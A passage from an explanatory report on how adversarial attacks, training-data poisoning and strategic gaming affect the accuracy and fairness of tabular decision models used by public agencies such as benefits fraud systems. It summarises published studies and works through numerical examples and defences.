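| Logistic, ordinary | 76.5% | 64.1% | 18.9 | 23.9 | +12.2 |
| Logistic, hardened | 74.0% | 71.9% | 18.5 | 19.2 | +17.3 |
| Logistic, hardened with budget | 69.1% | 67.3% | 9.1 | 9.2 | −3.0 |
| Network, ordinary | 78.3% | 62.8% | 18.6 | 24.2 | +8.0 |
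| Network, hardened | 77.5% | 74.2% | 18.3 | 18.9 | +8.7 |
| Network, hardened with budget | 74.3% | 71.1% | 10.0 | 9.6 | −8.7 |

Under the strongest attack, hardening the models through adversarial training raised balanced accuracy by 7.77 percentage points for logistic regression and 11.45 for the network. The attack widened the ordinary models' parity gaps by 4.91 and 5.58 points, respectively, and hardening removed 85.7% and 89.5% of that increase. But hardening barely changed the gap on unaltered data, which stayed above 18 points in both models.

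Hardening also reduced robustness bias, which in this case disadvantaged men. The strongest attack overturned 18.9% of the ordinary logistic model's correct predictions about men and 6.3% of those about women. After hardening, the attack overturned 3.3% for men and 0.7% for women.

The hardened logistic model did worse on equal opportunity, however. On unaltered data, hardening lowered the true-positive rate from 61.6% to 57.6% for men and from 49.4% to 40.2% for women. If the prediction decided who got a loan, the approval rate for qualified women would have fallen more than twice as far as the rate for qualified men. Results varied considerably across the three runs, but under the strongest attack the hardened model had the wider gap between men's and women's true-positive rates in all three. The neural network showed little change. Rivas and Frank also cite a 2021 study by Sooksatra and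 Rivas in which adversarial training on the same data worsened a measure based on equalized odds.

The timing of the attacks also matters. When the researchers trained a network on a fixed set of altered records, made in advance by attacking an ordinary model, it reached 78.6% balanced accuracy on unaltered data but only 4.5% under the strongest attack. That attack exploited the new model's weaknesses instead of the old one's. An agency that adds past fraud attempts to its training data may therefore not have hardened its model.

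### Why the parity budget reversed the gap

The budget, τ, caps the squared difference between the average predicted probabilities for men and women. The table's value of τ, 0.015, allows a difference of about 12 percentage points. After each pass through the data, the computer measures the difference on attacked records and increases the penalty if the squared difference exceeds τ. The budget does not directly limit the parity gap, because that gap depends on how many people cross the threshold rather than on their average scores.

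With this budget, the parity gap under attack was about half as large as with hardening alone. Balanced accuracy fell by 4.59 points for logistic regression and 3.11 for the network, but both models still scored higher than the ordinary ones. The true-positive rate, initially lower for women, was now higher for them.

A short identity explains the reversal. The share of a group that receives a positive prediction is, as before, π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR, where the base rate π is now the share of high earners. Subtracting the women's share (w) from the men's (m) and rearranging gives

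parity gap = π_m(TPR_m − TPR_w) + (1 − π_m)(FPR_m − FPR_w) + (π_m − π_w)(TPR_w − FPR_w).

The published rates imply that about 31% of men and 11% of women in the data were high earners. For the hardened logistic model, the three terms then contribute about 5.4, 5.4 and 7.6 points. The last term is the gap that would remain if men had the same true-positive and false-positive rates as women, and it exists only because a larger share of men were high earners.

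The budget could barely change that last term, which rose slightly to 8.4 points. Cutting the whole gap to 9.1 points therefore required reducing the sum of the other two terms to almost zero, and they ended at −0.9 and 1.6. Any budget that pushes the gap well below 8 points must give women a higher true-positive rate than men, a higher false-positive rate, or both. With the tightest budget, the logistic model's parity gap on unaltered data was only 1.3 points, but women's true-positive rate was 17.9 points higher than men's. Under the strongest attack, this model's balanced accuracy was 59.0%, lower than the ordinary model's.

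Most of the change came from giving men fewer positive predictions. At τ = 0.015, the hardened logistic model's true-positive rate fell by 15.8 points for men and rose by 4.5 for women, a combined shift of 20.3 points, compared with a starting gap of 17.3. For every 1,000 people of each sex, 84 fewer men and about 10 more women received a positive prediction. A public body that used such a model to allocate training places would have to explain why it narrowed the gap largely by turning more men away.

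The exact budget at which the true-positive gap changes sign is uncertain, because at τ = 0.015 the gap still favoured men in one of the three logistic runs under the strongest attack. The experiment also lacks an ordinary model with a parity budget, so it can't show whether hardening means giving up more to reach parity or whether the budget would have had the same effect on an ordinary model. The training attack was also weaker than the one in the final test. Its ten steps of 0.01 could move a numeric input by at most 0.1 standard deviations, compared with 0.3 in the test.

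### What can a claimant actually change?

Slightly altering any pixel of a photograph still leaves a photograph, but the same method applied to a form can produce an impossible record, such as a claimant who is 0.7 married and 0.3 single. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025), a systematic review, distinguishes three kinds of constraint: fields that nobody can change, such as age or blood type, rules about permitted values, and rules that link one field to another. The experiment by Rivas and Frank meets only some of these constraints. It never splits a category, but it changes people's ages and can raise a person's years of education without changing the recorded qualification.

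In *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026) offer a tool that rounds numbers, forces each record into one category and gives less weight to successful attacks that needed implausibly large changes. But the tool's limit on plausible changes lets every category in a record change at once, so a record can pass as plausible even though no applicant could have produced it.

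*FraudBench* (Zeng, Bi and colleagues, 2026) shows how much such choices affect the result. One of its datasets contains loans, and the amount, interest rate and term of a loan determine its monthly instalment. A $10,000 loan over 36 months at 1% a month has an instalment of $332. If an attack lowers the amount to $9,500 but leaves the instalment unchanged, the lender's system can reject the record before it reaches the model.

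Zeng and colleagues first attacked a neural network without rules to keep the altered records valid, then discarded the invalid ones. On average, only 3.7 successful attacks remained, which made the network look almost perfectly safe. They then recalculated the loan instalment after every step of the attack and changed only fields that a borrower controls, such as income or the purpose of the loan. This time an average of 2,832.3 attacks succeeded, all with valid records, so the low count in the first test was due to a poorly designed attack.

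The same precautions had a different effect on a dataset of online payments. Keeping the categories valid raised the number of successful attacks from 0 to 93.7, but freezing the fields outside the attacker's control cut it to 4.3. The loan model's predictions depended heavily on what borrowers said about themselves, whereas the payment model's depended mostly on information the payer could not change. A benefits agency may therefore protect a model better by replacing declared earnings with employers' records than by using adversarial training.

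Adversarial training still helped against realistic attacks. On the loan data, it raised the network's score for ranking bad loans above good ones under attack from 0.105 to 0.316, about what the unhardened network scored with no attack. Cutting off extreme input values, a defence that needs less computation, made no difference on the loan data and did harm elsewhere.

Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring*, also restricted their attacks to fields that loan applicants can alter. Models trained against one gradient-based attack resisted other gradient-based attacks well but random corruption of the data poorly. Training on a mixture of attacks gave the most balanced protection. Honest mistakes on a form are more like random corruption than an optimised attack, so a model that withstands deliberate manipulation may still be unreliable for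 a claimant who mistypes her pay.

The size of a change is also a poor guide to how hard it is to make. *CaFA* (2025) notes that researchers disagree about how to measure an attacker's effort. Some use distance measures from image research, while others count the altered fields or estimate the financial cost. Understating cash earnings by £200 costs nothing until somebody checks, whereas forging a single payslip may take skill and money. The difficulty also differs between people. A self-employed claimant can hide earnings more easily than an employee with the same score whose employer reports her wages to the tax authority.

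Restricting the attack to fields that claimants control makes it more realistic but also changes what the model learns. Suppose that in the invented fraud model, a is a figure the claimant declares and b describes the claimant's postcode and comes from an official register, so the attack can change only a. In the training round described earlier, the attack makes the two claims identical in a but leaves them different in b. The update then keeps the weight on a at 0.60 and raises the weight on b to 0.31, whereas ordinary training would have raised both. Over many rounds, the postcode gains weight relative to the declared figure. Yurochkin and colleagues' fairness training had the opposite effect because its search could change the postcode freely.

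Something similar may have happened in Rivas and Frank's experiment. The attack left marital status, occupation and family relationship fixed, and these fields reveal a lot about a person's sex. If the hardened logistic model gave them more weight, that could explain why women's true-positive rate fell so far, but the researchers did not test this. An agency can check for this shift by changing "husband" to "wife", or one postcode to another, and comparing how many decisions change in the original model and in the hardened one.

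## Does enforcing fairness make a model easier to attack?

Hardening a model can widen the gaps between groups, and closing those gaps can make the model easier to attack. An agency can close them by training the model under a fairness constraint, which limits how far its results may differ between groups. The constraint gives each record from a small group more influence, so someone who poisons a few of those records can change decisions about everyone. The constraint can also move the decision threshold closer to many people's scores, which makes evasion easier.

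### What fifty false records can do

Suppose an agency trains a fraud model on 10,000 past claims, 9,500 from a majority group and 500 from a minority. Ten percent of the claims in each group are fraudulent. The model finds 60% of the frauds, 570 in the majority and 30 in the minority, and flags no honest claims. The frauds it misses look exactly like honest claims.

A corrupt official then adds 50 ordinary-looking minority claims and falsely labels them as fraud. Without a fairness constraint, training would leave the model unchanged, because flagging claims like these would also mean flagging many more honest ones. But the minority now has 100 recorded frauds, of which the model finds only 30, so the group's recorded true-positive rate has fallen from 60% to 30%. A constrained model has to close a gap between the groups that exists only in the records, and the way to do so with the least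 added error depends on the fairness criterion.

| Criterion enforced | Cheapest way to meet it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | No change | No new errors |
| Demographic parity | Flag a few more minority claims at random | About 3 needless checks |
| Equal opportunity | Flag 43% of the minority's unflagged claims at random | About 193 needless checks, all in the minority |
| Equalized odds | Find only 30% of frauds in the majority | 285 more frauds missed |

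The remedy used for equal opportunity doesn't work under equalized odds, because the agency would also have to flag 43% of honest majority claimants, or about 3,700 people. It makes fewer errors by missing more majority frauds instead. The false records make up 0.5% of the data, yet they halve the rate at which the agency catches fraud among the majority, who are 95% of the population.

Blum, Okoroafor and colleagues (2023), in *On the Vulnerability of Fairness Constrained Learning to Malicious Noise*, calculated how much an attacker can distort a group's figures. If the attacker controls a share α of the training data, and the group makes up a share r of the genuine data, the group's recorded selection rate can change by at most

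α / ((1 − α)r + α).

An attacker who controls 1% of the data can shift the rate by up to 2 percentage points for a group that makes up half the population, and by up to 17 points for a group that makes up 5%. The true-positive rate is calculated only from the group's fraudulent claims, so if a tenth of claims are fraudulent, the limit for the smaller group rises to 67 points.

### An attack that used only genuine records

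Chang, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *On Adversarial Bias and the Robustness of Fair Machine Learning*, ran the founding experiment on poisoning fair models. They trained logistic regression on the COMPAS data and required equalized odds between Black and white defendants, either exactly or within a set tolerance. The attacker added training records equal to 10% of the clean data. In one version of the attack, the attacker could only choose which genuine records to add, without changing their outcomes.

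The table shows the gap between the two groups on clean test data, measured as the larger of the differences in their false-positive and false-negative rates. The standard attack was an earlier one designed for models without a fairness constraint. All figures are averages over 100 runs.

| Model | No attack | Standard attack | Attack designed for fair models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 0.21 | 0.26 | Not reported |
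| Gap of up to 0.1 allowed in training | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| Gap of up to 0.01 allowed in training | 0.06 | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| Exact equality in training | 0.07 | 0.27 | 0.53 |

Both models constrained to near or exact equality ended up less fair than the unconstrained one. Letting the attacker also flip labels raised their gaps only slightly, to 0.39 and 0.55. Choosing the records carefully mattered much more, since records picked at random left gaps of 0.11 and 0.13.

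The attack placed most of its records in the smallest subgroup, Black defendants with the rarer outcome. Unconstrained models got nearly all of these records wrong, so the poison had little effect on those models. The model with a tolerance of 0.01 got about a fifth of the records right, and almost two-fifths when the attacker added twice as many, but its accuracy on the clean data fell. With twice the poison, the fair models were hardly more accurate than a rule that always predicts the most common outcome. Most of the lost accuracy was in the majority group.

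These figures probably overstate the danger to a real agency. Chang and colleagues removed "hard examples" from the clean training and test data. These are records with a large loss under a model trained on the whole dataset. They then put hard examples into the pool from which the attacker chose. The attacker could therefore add the kind of case that the clean data lacked, whereas an agency's files would already contain many unusual cases. The attacker also knew the training data, the type of model and the fairness constraint.

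The results also do not show that an agency should abandon the constraint. Without an attack, the model with a tolerance of 0.01 had a gap of 0.06, compared with 0.21 for the unconstrained model. Taken at face value, the figures give the constrained model a smaller expected gap unless the chance of such an attack exceeds about 58%. The break-even chance is 34% for exact equality and 77% for the looser tolerance of 0.1. An agency worried about its data could therefore loosen the constraint instead of dropping it.

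### Moving the threshold towards the crowd

Tran, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *On the Effects of Fairness to Adversarial Vulnerability*, studied evasion instead of poisoning. They proved that, in a simple two-class case, equalising error rates brings the threshold closer to the data on average.

The earlier example with two bell curves satisfies the conditions of the proof. Moving its threshold from −0.34 to −0.67 makes the error rate 9.1% for both groups, up from 4.8% for honest claims and down from 12.1% for frauds. It also brings the threshold closer to the tightly packed honest scores. If an attacker can push every score by 1 in the wrong direction, the average error rate is 28.6% at the new threshold, compared with 25.3% at the original one.

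The more likely threat to a benefits agency is that only fraudsters alter their data. In that case, the equal-error threshold misses 20.2% of frauds, while the original threshold misses 25.1%. Equalising the error rates therefore makes this system harder to cheat, but it also subjects nearly twice as many honest people to checks.

The proof also treats the two classes as the two groups, so we can learn little from it about balancing women against men. The research on cats and cars has the same limitation. Tran and colleagues found the same pattern as the proof in neural networks. They measured boundary errors, which are correct predictions that a small change to the input can overturn. On a collection of face photographs, networks trained for fairness had boundary errors up to 9% larger than ordinary ones.

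### Attacks that aim at unfairness

Chang and colleagues' attacker wanted to make the model inaccurate, and the unfairness was a side effect. Other attackers might want to make the model unfair and try to keep it accurate so that nobody notices.

*Adversarial Bias* (Chan and Tong, 2025) analyses an attack of this kind on naive Bayes, a simple classifier that treats each detail about a person as separate evidence. The attacker adds false records in which the outcome always matches the person's group and the other details are random. With enough of these records, the classifier gives every member of one group a positive prediction and every member of the other a negative one. The proof assumes that the attacker can add unlimited records and that the classifier uses group membership as an input. An agency can block this direct form of the attack by leaving that input out, though a postcode could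 partly replace it.

Chan and Tong also built a practical version of the attack with a limited budget. It made several types of model much less fair than earlier attacks did, often with similar or only slightly lower accuracy. None of these models had a fairness constraint, so removing such a constraint would not eliminate the risk.

An attacker can also corrupt the record of who belongs to which group. Suppose groups A and B each have 500 people, and a model flags 100 in A and 50 in B. If someone changes the recorded group of 29 flagged people from A to B, the recorded rates become 71 out of 471 in A and 79 out of 529 in B, or about 15% each. The model would then satisfy a demographic parity constraint, even though it still flags people in A twice as often. People who misreport their group for fear of discrimination could have a similar effect.

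*To be Robust and to be Fair* describes an attack on fairness that changes people's inputs at the time of decision, raising predictions for the favoured group and lowering them for the other. On photographs of celebrities, small changes increased the gap in true-positive rates between younger and older people from 0.03 to 0.86. A single claimant could not carry out this attack, because it alters the data of both groups, but someone who controls the data feed might be able to.

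A fraud ring has a motive to make a public agency's model miss fraud. The ring can submit many claims, but officials decide how to label them. *Towards Fair and Robust Classification* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives a similar example from criminal justice, in which an attacker helps particular defendants get a low risk score.

Insiders have better access to the training data. A caseworker who records outcomes can falsify labels. A manager or contractor who decides which closed cases go into the data can choose among genuine cases without falsifying anything, which is all that Chang and colleagues' attacker needed to do. Someone hostile to a community might use that access to send more of its members for checks, and someone who wanted to discredit the agency might use it to cause a scandal. The experiments in this area use benchmark datasets and do not document such an attack on a real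 agency.

Ordinary enforcement can distort the data in the same way an attacker can. If officials investigate only the strangest claims from a small group, the frauds recorded for that group will be unrepresentative. Chang and colleagues note that this kind of attack resembles historical discrimination and selection bias. An agency therefore has reason to test a fair model against badly chosen records even if it trusts its staff.

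### Is the conflict fundamental?

Chang and colleagues suspected a fundamental trade-off between fairness and robustness. The strongest support for that view is a proof by Konstantinov and Lampert (2021), in *Fairness-Aware PAC Learning from Corrupted Data*. The proof assumes an attacker who controls a random share of the training records and knows everything about the learning method. In some situations, this attacker can force any method to produce an overly biased model, however much data the agency collects. The excess unfairness is inversely proportional to the size of the smaller group, so halving the group roughly doubles the excess. In some cases the model is still as accurate as possible, so checking its accuracy would not reveal the attack.

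This worst-case result concerns demographic parity and equal opportunity, and assumes the agency must pick one rule from a fixed set. Blum and colleagues drop that restriction by letting the agency follow its rule most of the time and otherwise decide by a weighted coin toss, with different probabilities for each group. These small random adjustments can correct a false gap without replacing the whole rule.

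The loss of accuracy then depends on the criterion. For demographic parity and calibration, it is at most proportional to the attacker's share of the data, α, and no method can do better even without a fairness constraint. For equal opportunity, it is proportional to the square root of α. Ignoring constant factors, an attacker with 1% of the data causes a loss of about 1 percentage point under demographic parity or calibration and 10 points under equal opportunity. For equalized odds and predictive parity, even a very small α can cause a large loss in the worst case.

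The worst cases involve small groups. In the argument about predictive parity, the minority's share of the population equals the attacker's share of the data, so the attacker can add a copy of every minority record with the opposite label. The data then no longer distinguishes the group's fraudulent claims from its honest ones. Predictions for the minority become no better than chance, and the parity constraint forces predictions for the majority to be equally poor.

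Blum and colleagues' more hopeful results should also be interpreted cautiously, because they concern overall accuracy, which can be high even when a model serves a minority badly. The researchers acknowledge that a model can keep the best possible overall accuracy even when the attacker has destroyed almost all the information about the smaller group. Their remedy also uses group membership and a lottery, which might be suitable for choosing whom to check but not for deciding who committed fraud.

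Recent experiments confirm that the form of the constraint matters. *Robustness of Fairness-Constrained Classification under Data Poisoning Attacks*, a master's thesis by Ruiz Guinazu (2026), compared two ways of enforcing demographic parity on five datasets. One limits the link between a person's group and their distance from the decision boundary, and the other limits the link between group and predicted probability. When an attack poisoned 15% of the data, the average gap in selection rates under the boundary constraint rose from about 0.07 to 0.22, while accuracy stayed flat. Under the probability constraint, the gap was only 0.06, but accuracy fell. An agency that monitored only accuracy would therefore have noticed the attack under the probability constraint but missed it under the boundary constraint, where the model had become discriminatory.

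Ruiz Guinazu also tested the attack that changes people's recorded group. It raised the average gap for the probability-based model by 0.124 under the tightest constraint, from 0.063 to 0.187, but by only 0.044 under the loosest. Chang and colleagues had likewise found that tighter constraints were easier to exploit.

In his thesis, Ruiz Guinazu found that neither attack had a significant effect on an unconstrained model, and he concludes that the fairness constraint is the sole source of the vulnerability. That conclusion is too strong. One attack changed the recorded groups, which an unconstrained model never uses in training, so it could not have affected that model. The other was an early design that he describes as unstable, and Chan and Tong's newer attack worked on unconstrained models.

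Overall, the evidence suggests that enforcing fairness makes a model easier to attack mainly when an agency ties everyone's decisions to a rate it estimates from few records. Equalized odds relies on such estimates more than demographic parity does. For a very small group, though, no fairness criterion can recover information that an attacker has swamped with corrupted data.

### Defences and what they cost

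Fair adversarial training combines a fairness constraint with training on altered inputs. *To be Robust and to be Fair* found in experiments that fairness methods alone gave little protection when an attacker altered the inputs, ordinary adversarial training gave more, and fair adversarial training gave the most. The paper also argues that robustness to attacks on accuracy and robustness to attacks on fairness support each other, because both attacks push many of the same people's scores in the same direction. For example, both lower the scores of people in the disadvantaged group who deserve a positive prediction.

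The protection covers only small changes to the inputs of a trained model, so it doesn't defend against poisoned training data. The researchers used the largest input changes at which training still worked, which were 0.2 for census data but only 0.005 for COMPAS.

Sun and colleagues found that a model has to be trained for fairness and robustness together. When they made a model fair first, hardening it against attacks brought the bias back. Training for both at once met their targets for demographic parity and robustness on tabular data, with a small loss of accuracy. Joint training worked less well for Tran and colleagues on face photographs, where stronger protection significantly increased errors on unaltered images.

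A simpler defence limits how much any one record can affect the model. Tran and colleagues cap the loss from each record at 1, so a case far on the wrong side of the threshold counts no more than one moderately on the wrong side. On the face photographs, the cap reduced ordinary errors and boundary errors in the fair networks. It is based on the assumption that extreme cases deserve less weight, whereas Hashimoto and colleagues' method for protecting unknown minorities gives them more.

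The same idea can limit the influence of a whole organisation. Several councils might train a shared fraud model by sending updates to a central server while keeping their records private. Trivedi, Kaaniche and colleagues (2026), in *Fairis*, propose that the server weight each participant's update in proportion to

η − F,

where F is the gap in true-positive rates between groups in that participant's own model, and η is slightly more than 1. If η is 1.01, two councils have gaps of 0.3 and a malicious one has a gap of 0.8, the malicious council's weight is 13% instead of a third. The server also caps the size of every update, since an attacker could otherwise make up for a low weight by sending a larger one. In the experiments this cap cut between 9% and 31% of honest updates.

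On Taiwanese credit-card data, the method cut a stealthy attacker's weight to 41–54% below an equal share. The attacker's accuracy was within four percentage points of normal, so an accuracy check would probably have missed it. On census data, the honest participants' models were so unfair that a similar attacker received slightly more than an equal share. Reducing an attacker's weight did not always make the honest participants' models fairer.

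Fairis assumes that an attacker who sabotages a model will truthfully report how unfair it is. Trivedi and colleagues call this their most serious limitation and suggest requiring a cryptographic proof that each participant has calculated its score correctly. Even truthful scores can mislead. The researchers give a computer-checked example in which a model's fairness gap is zero within every council but 0.98 across all councils combined.

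Konstantinov and Lampert place more emphasis on strict data collection. An agency can log where its data came from, including who entered each label, who changed it and when. The log would help to trace a false label, provided that insiders cannot edit it and somebody reads it. But every record in Chang and colleagues' sampling attack was authentic. To prevent that attack, the agency also has to decide in advance how it will select training cases, and record which cases it leaves out.

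Checking the data takes staff time, but the agency can concentrate on the most influential records. In the example with 50 false labels, officials could find all of them by re-examining the minority's 100 recorded frauds, about 1% of the training data. They should work from existing files where possible, because contacting the claimants again would further burden the group the constraint is supposed to protect.

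## Who bears the cost when people adapt to a decision rule?

Ordinary applicants also adapt to a decision rule, for example by paying an adviser or collecting extra documents. An agency that expects this can set a higher threshold, but deserving people then have to meet it too, and some can do so with much less money or effort than others.

### One threshold, two groups

Research on strategic classification follows Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues in modeling adaptation to a decision rule as a two-move game. The decision-maker publishes the rule, then people adapt if a better decision is worth more to them than the change costs.

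Suppose a benefit is worth £1,000 to everyone who applies, and people with a true score of 0.5 or more deserve it. Raising a recorded score by 0.1 costs £500 in group A and £1,000 in group B. Nobody spends more than the benefit is worth, so people in group A can raise their scores by up to 0.2 and people in group B by up to 0.1.

If the agency sets the threshold at 0.5, it also pays people whose true scores are as low as 0.3 in group A and 0.4 in group B. To keep out every undeserving applicant, it raises the threshold to 0.7. Two deserving applicants, one from each group, have a true score of 0.55. The applicant in group A spends £750 to reach 0.7 and gets the benefit. The applicant in group B would have to spend £1,500, so she doesn't try, and the agency turns her down. *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification* (2026) proves that a fixed threshold still violates individual fairness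 in a game of this kind.

The table compares three thresholds, assuming the groups are the same size and true scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The cost columns show the social burden on each group, including the £1,500 that the applicant in group B would have needed but never spends.

| Threshold | Undeserving people paid, as a share of A | Undeserving people paid, as a share of B | Deserving people refused, as a share of B | Average cost to the deserving in A | Average cost to the deserving in B |
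|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20% | 10% | 0% | £0 | £0 |
| 0.6 | 10% | 0% | 0% | £50 | £100 |
| 0.7 | 0% | 0% | 10% | £200 | £400 |

Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.6 cuts the agency's overall error rate from 15% to 5%. Raising it further to 0.7 leaves the error rate at 5%, but the agency now refuses deserving people in group B instead of paying undeserving people in group A, and the average cost to deserving people quadruples.

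Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan (2018) prove in *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* that this pattern is general. If one group can adapt more easily and the agency has to use the same rule for everyone, the agency makes only two kinds of mistake under its best rules. It accepts undeserving people from the group that adapts more easily and refuses deserving people from the other group. Thresholds of 0.7 for group A and 0.6 for group B would remove every error in the example, but an agency can rarely apply different rules to different groups, especially when a legally protected characteristic divides them.

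Costs in this model include time, information and hardship, so the same £200 fee is a greater cost to a poor household. But a poor household may also need the benefit more and be willing to give up more to get it. Hu and colleagues combine these factors into a single cost, so an agency would have to find out for each benefit which group is at a disadvantage.

### The price of accuracy

In *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, Milli, Miller and colleagues prove that an agency can't become more accurate by anticipating manipulation without raising the social burden. They rank people by how likely they are to deserve a favourable decision, given their features. They assume that looking less deserving costs nothing, and that looking more deserving costs more the further a person moves up this ranking.

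An applicant who adapts does only what she must to be accepted, so she aims for the lowest likelihood of deserving the benefit that the rule will accept. Any rule, however complicated, therefore works like a threshold on that likelihood. If nobody adapted, the most accurate threshold would be 50%. When people adapt, some who start below that threshold manage to pass it. Lowering it would admit still more people who probably don't deserve the benefit, so the agency can improve its accuracy only by raising it. Deserving people below the new threshold then have to change more to be accepted, and nobody has to change less.

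As the threshold rises, accuracy improves up to a point and then declines, while the burden keeps growing. Thresholds above that point are worse for both the agency and applicants. Below it, the agency has to choose between accuracy and burden, and Milli and colleagues criticise earlier research for always choosing accuracy. In their example, an organisation is distributing aid after a natural disaster. People in real need may find it very hard to change their data, but false claims use up scarce supplies, so the researchers recommend an intermediate threshold.

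The theorem takes the available data as given, so it does not cover an agency that replaces declared earnings with employers' records. The assumption about costs is also restrictive. Hu and colleagues point out that a student can raise her test score with a preparation course but cannot change last year's grades. A university could respond by giving more weight to grades, without raising its overall standard.

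Milli and colleagues also prove that a higher threshold widens the gap in burden between groups in two situations. In the first, everyone faces the same costs, but deserving members of one group tend to have lower scores. For example, an employer may treat grammatical mistakes in an application as a sign of carelessness, which puts good candidates who are not native speakers further from the threshold. In the second, both groups have the same scores, but one pays κ times as much for any change. The gap in burden is then

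(κ − 1) × the burden on the low-cost group.

In the benefit example, κ is 2, so the gap equals group A's burden, which is £50 at a threshold of 0.6 and £200 at 0.7.

The researchers illustrated the first situation with 301,536 US credit scores. Among borrowers who repaid their loans, Black borrowers tended to have lower scores than white borrowers. If an extra point costs everyone the same, a lender that raises its threshold to guard against manipulation widens the gap in burden between these two groups. Because the cost of a point is assumed, the exercise shows the direction of the effect but not its size. Few researchers have measured such costs, although Björkegren and colleagues did so in a field experiment in Kenya.

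### A subsidy that helps nobody it is meant for

An agency could try to help group B by paying for documents or advice. Suppose it starts with a threshold of 0.6 and then covers half of group B's costs. People in group B can now raise their scores by 0.2 as well, so the agency adopts a threshold of 0.7, which would sort both groups perfectly.

Before the change, a deserving person in group B with a score of 0.55 spent £500 to reach 0.6. Even with the subsidy, she now spends £750 of her own money to reach 0.7. Someone at 0.65 used to spend nothing and now spends £250. Deserving people in group A also pay more, some undeserving people in group A lose the benefit, and no applicant in either group is better off.

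Hu and colleagues prove that this can happen even when the agency chooses the subsidy and the threshold together to minimise its errors and spending. In their main example, the agency pays 44% of the disadvantaged group's costs but raises the threshold from 0.40 to 0.55. It then refuses some deserving members of that group whom it would have accepted without the subsidy.

Some of the harm in these examples falls on undeserving people, who lose something they should not have had, so it is not a serious objection. The loss to deserving people is harder to defend. Hu and colleagues prove that such cases exist, but not that they are common. As a safeguard, they suggest that the agency can offer the subsidy and keep its old standard. If the standard stayed at 0.6 in the benefit example, the average cost to deserving people in group B would fall from £100 to £50. The agency would also pay undeserving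 people in group B who score between 0.4 and 0.5, as it already does in group A.

### Fair rules that become less fair

An agency might instead train its model to satisfy a group fairness criterion. Estornell, Das and colleagues (2023), in *Group-Fair Classification with Strategic Agents*, found that once people adapt, such a model can be less fair than one trained without the criterion, even by that criterion. They call this fairness reversal.

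Who loses out when people adapt depends on how the model closes the gap in selection rates between groups. Suppose an ordinary rule gives places in a training program to everyone who scores 0.5 or more, and many men score just above 0.5 while many women score just below it. A rule trained for demographic parity raises the threshold to 0.6, which excludes the cluster of men. If everyone can then raise their score by up to 0.1, those men can reach the new threshold, but the women just below 0.5 still can't.

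| | Men selected | Women selected | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rule, nobody adapts | 60% | 43% | 17 |
| Fair rule, nobody adapts | 40% | 38% | 2 |
| Ordinary rule, people adapt | 65% | 60% | 5 |
| Fair rule, people adapt | 60% | 43% | 17 |

The men whom the fair rule excluded are close to the new threshold, so they can easily qualify again. Under the ordinary rule, the people just below the threshold are mostly women, and adapting helps them most.

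Estornell and colleagues proved that for rules based on a single score, if the fair threshold is higher than the most accurate one, at least some amount of manipulation makes the fair rule less fair than the accurate one. They then simulated adaptation on five standard datasets and found that such reversals were common, though not universal. With US census data, one ordinary model selected 63% of men and 45% of women, while the fair model selected 42% and 39%. The fair model narrowed the gap mainly by selecting fewer men, and a reversal occurred when people adapted. With data on law students, the ordinary model selected 64% of white students and 35% of others, while the fair model selected 62% and 51%. This fair model narrowed the gap mostly by selecting more people from the disadvantaged group, and it remained fairer than the ordinary model over a wide range of manipulation.

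A stricter fair rule is harder to get past, so it can end up more accurate than the ordinary rule once people manipulate their data. In a fraud check, the strict way to close a gap between groups is to flag more people from the group that the model used to flag less. An agency that does this should test its model's fairness again after claimants have had time to adjust.

Individual fairness may also encourage manipulation. *Beyond Independent Manipulation* (2026) points out that people who expect similar applicants to get similar decisions can copy someone who has already succeeded.

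### Limiting the cost directly

A model can satisfy a fairness criterion and still impose higher costs on one group. At a threshold of 0.6 in the benefit example, every deserving person in both groups gets the benefit, so equal opportunity holds, but deserving people in group B bear twice the cost on average. In *Addressing Strategic Manipulation Disparities in Fair Classification* (2022), Keswani and Celis show that standard fairness constraints do not guarantee a smaller gap in costs. They propose training the model to directly lower the disadvantaged group's cost.

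In the example, the agency could require the two groups' average costs to differ by no more than £50. This would allow a threshold of 0.6 but not 0.7, and the overall error rate would be the same. But a rule that lowers the cost of adapting also lowers the cost of cheating. The proposal is most attractive where people adapt in lawful and useful ways, such as gaining a qualification, and least attractive where they adapt by hiding income.

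### Gaming or improvement?

Gaming changes a person's recorded features but not the quality the agency wants to measure, whereas improvement changes both. A borrower can lower the share of her available credit that she uses by opening a card she doesn't need or by paying off debt. Either may raise her credit score, but only paying off debt makes her a safer borrower. The lender may see the same figure in both cases.

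Some responses combine gaming the rule with real improvement. Courses for university entrance tests, for example, teach exam tricks along with some of the subject. The purpose of the decision also matters. A claimant who works fewer hours to stay under an income limit reports her lower income accurately, but the policy was not meant to encourage her to work less.

*Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) observes that most research on strategic classification assumes gaming. This assumption affects how strict the best rule is. Suppose that half of every rise in score in the benefit example reflects real improvement. Someone in group A who starts at 0.4 and records a score of 0.6 now has a true score of 0.5, so she deserves the benefit. A threshold of 0.6 then makes no mistakes in either group, and the agency has no reason to raise it to 0.7.

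The groups still don't have the same opportunities. A person in group A who starts at 0.45 can reach 0.6, and she becomes deserving by doing so. A person in group B who starts at the same score can't, so she stays at 0.45 and the agency correctly refuses her. An audit of error rates would find nothing wrong, because the difference between the two people has become real. Hu and colleagues warn that genuine improvement may be more troubling than gaming because it can make a growing inequality look justified.

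### Families who did not know how to play

People also differ in how well they understand a rule. *The Disparate Effects of Partial Information in Bayesian Strategic Learning* (Avasarala, Wang and Ziani, 2025) models two groups that see only a blurred version of a scoring rule. If people take this version at face value, the group that can adapt more easily can end up worse off than the other, because it puts a lot of effort into changes that barely affect the score. If people weigh it against what they already believed, the gap between the groups is often smallest when the agency reveals part of the rule. A smaller gap is not always an improvement, since in the face-value case both groups do best when they know the whole rule.

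Boston's system for assigning school places rewarded families who understood it. Parents ranked the schools they wanted. The city first considered only first choices, filling each school's places according to priorities such as where a child lived. It then gave any remaining places to children who had ranked the school second, and so on. A child who missed her first choice could therefore find that her second choice was already full, even if she had priority there.

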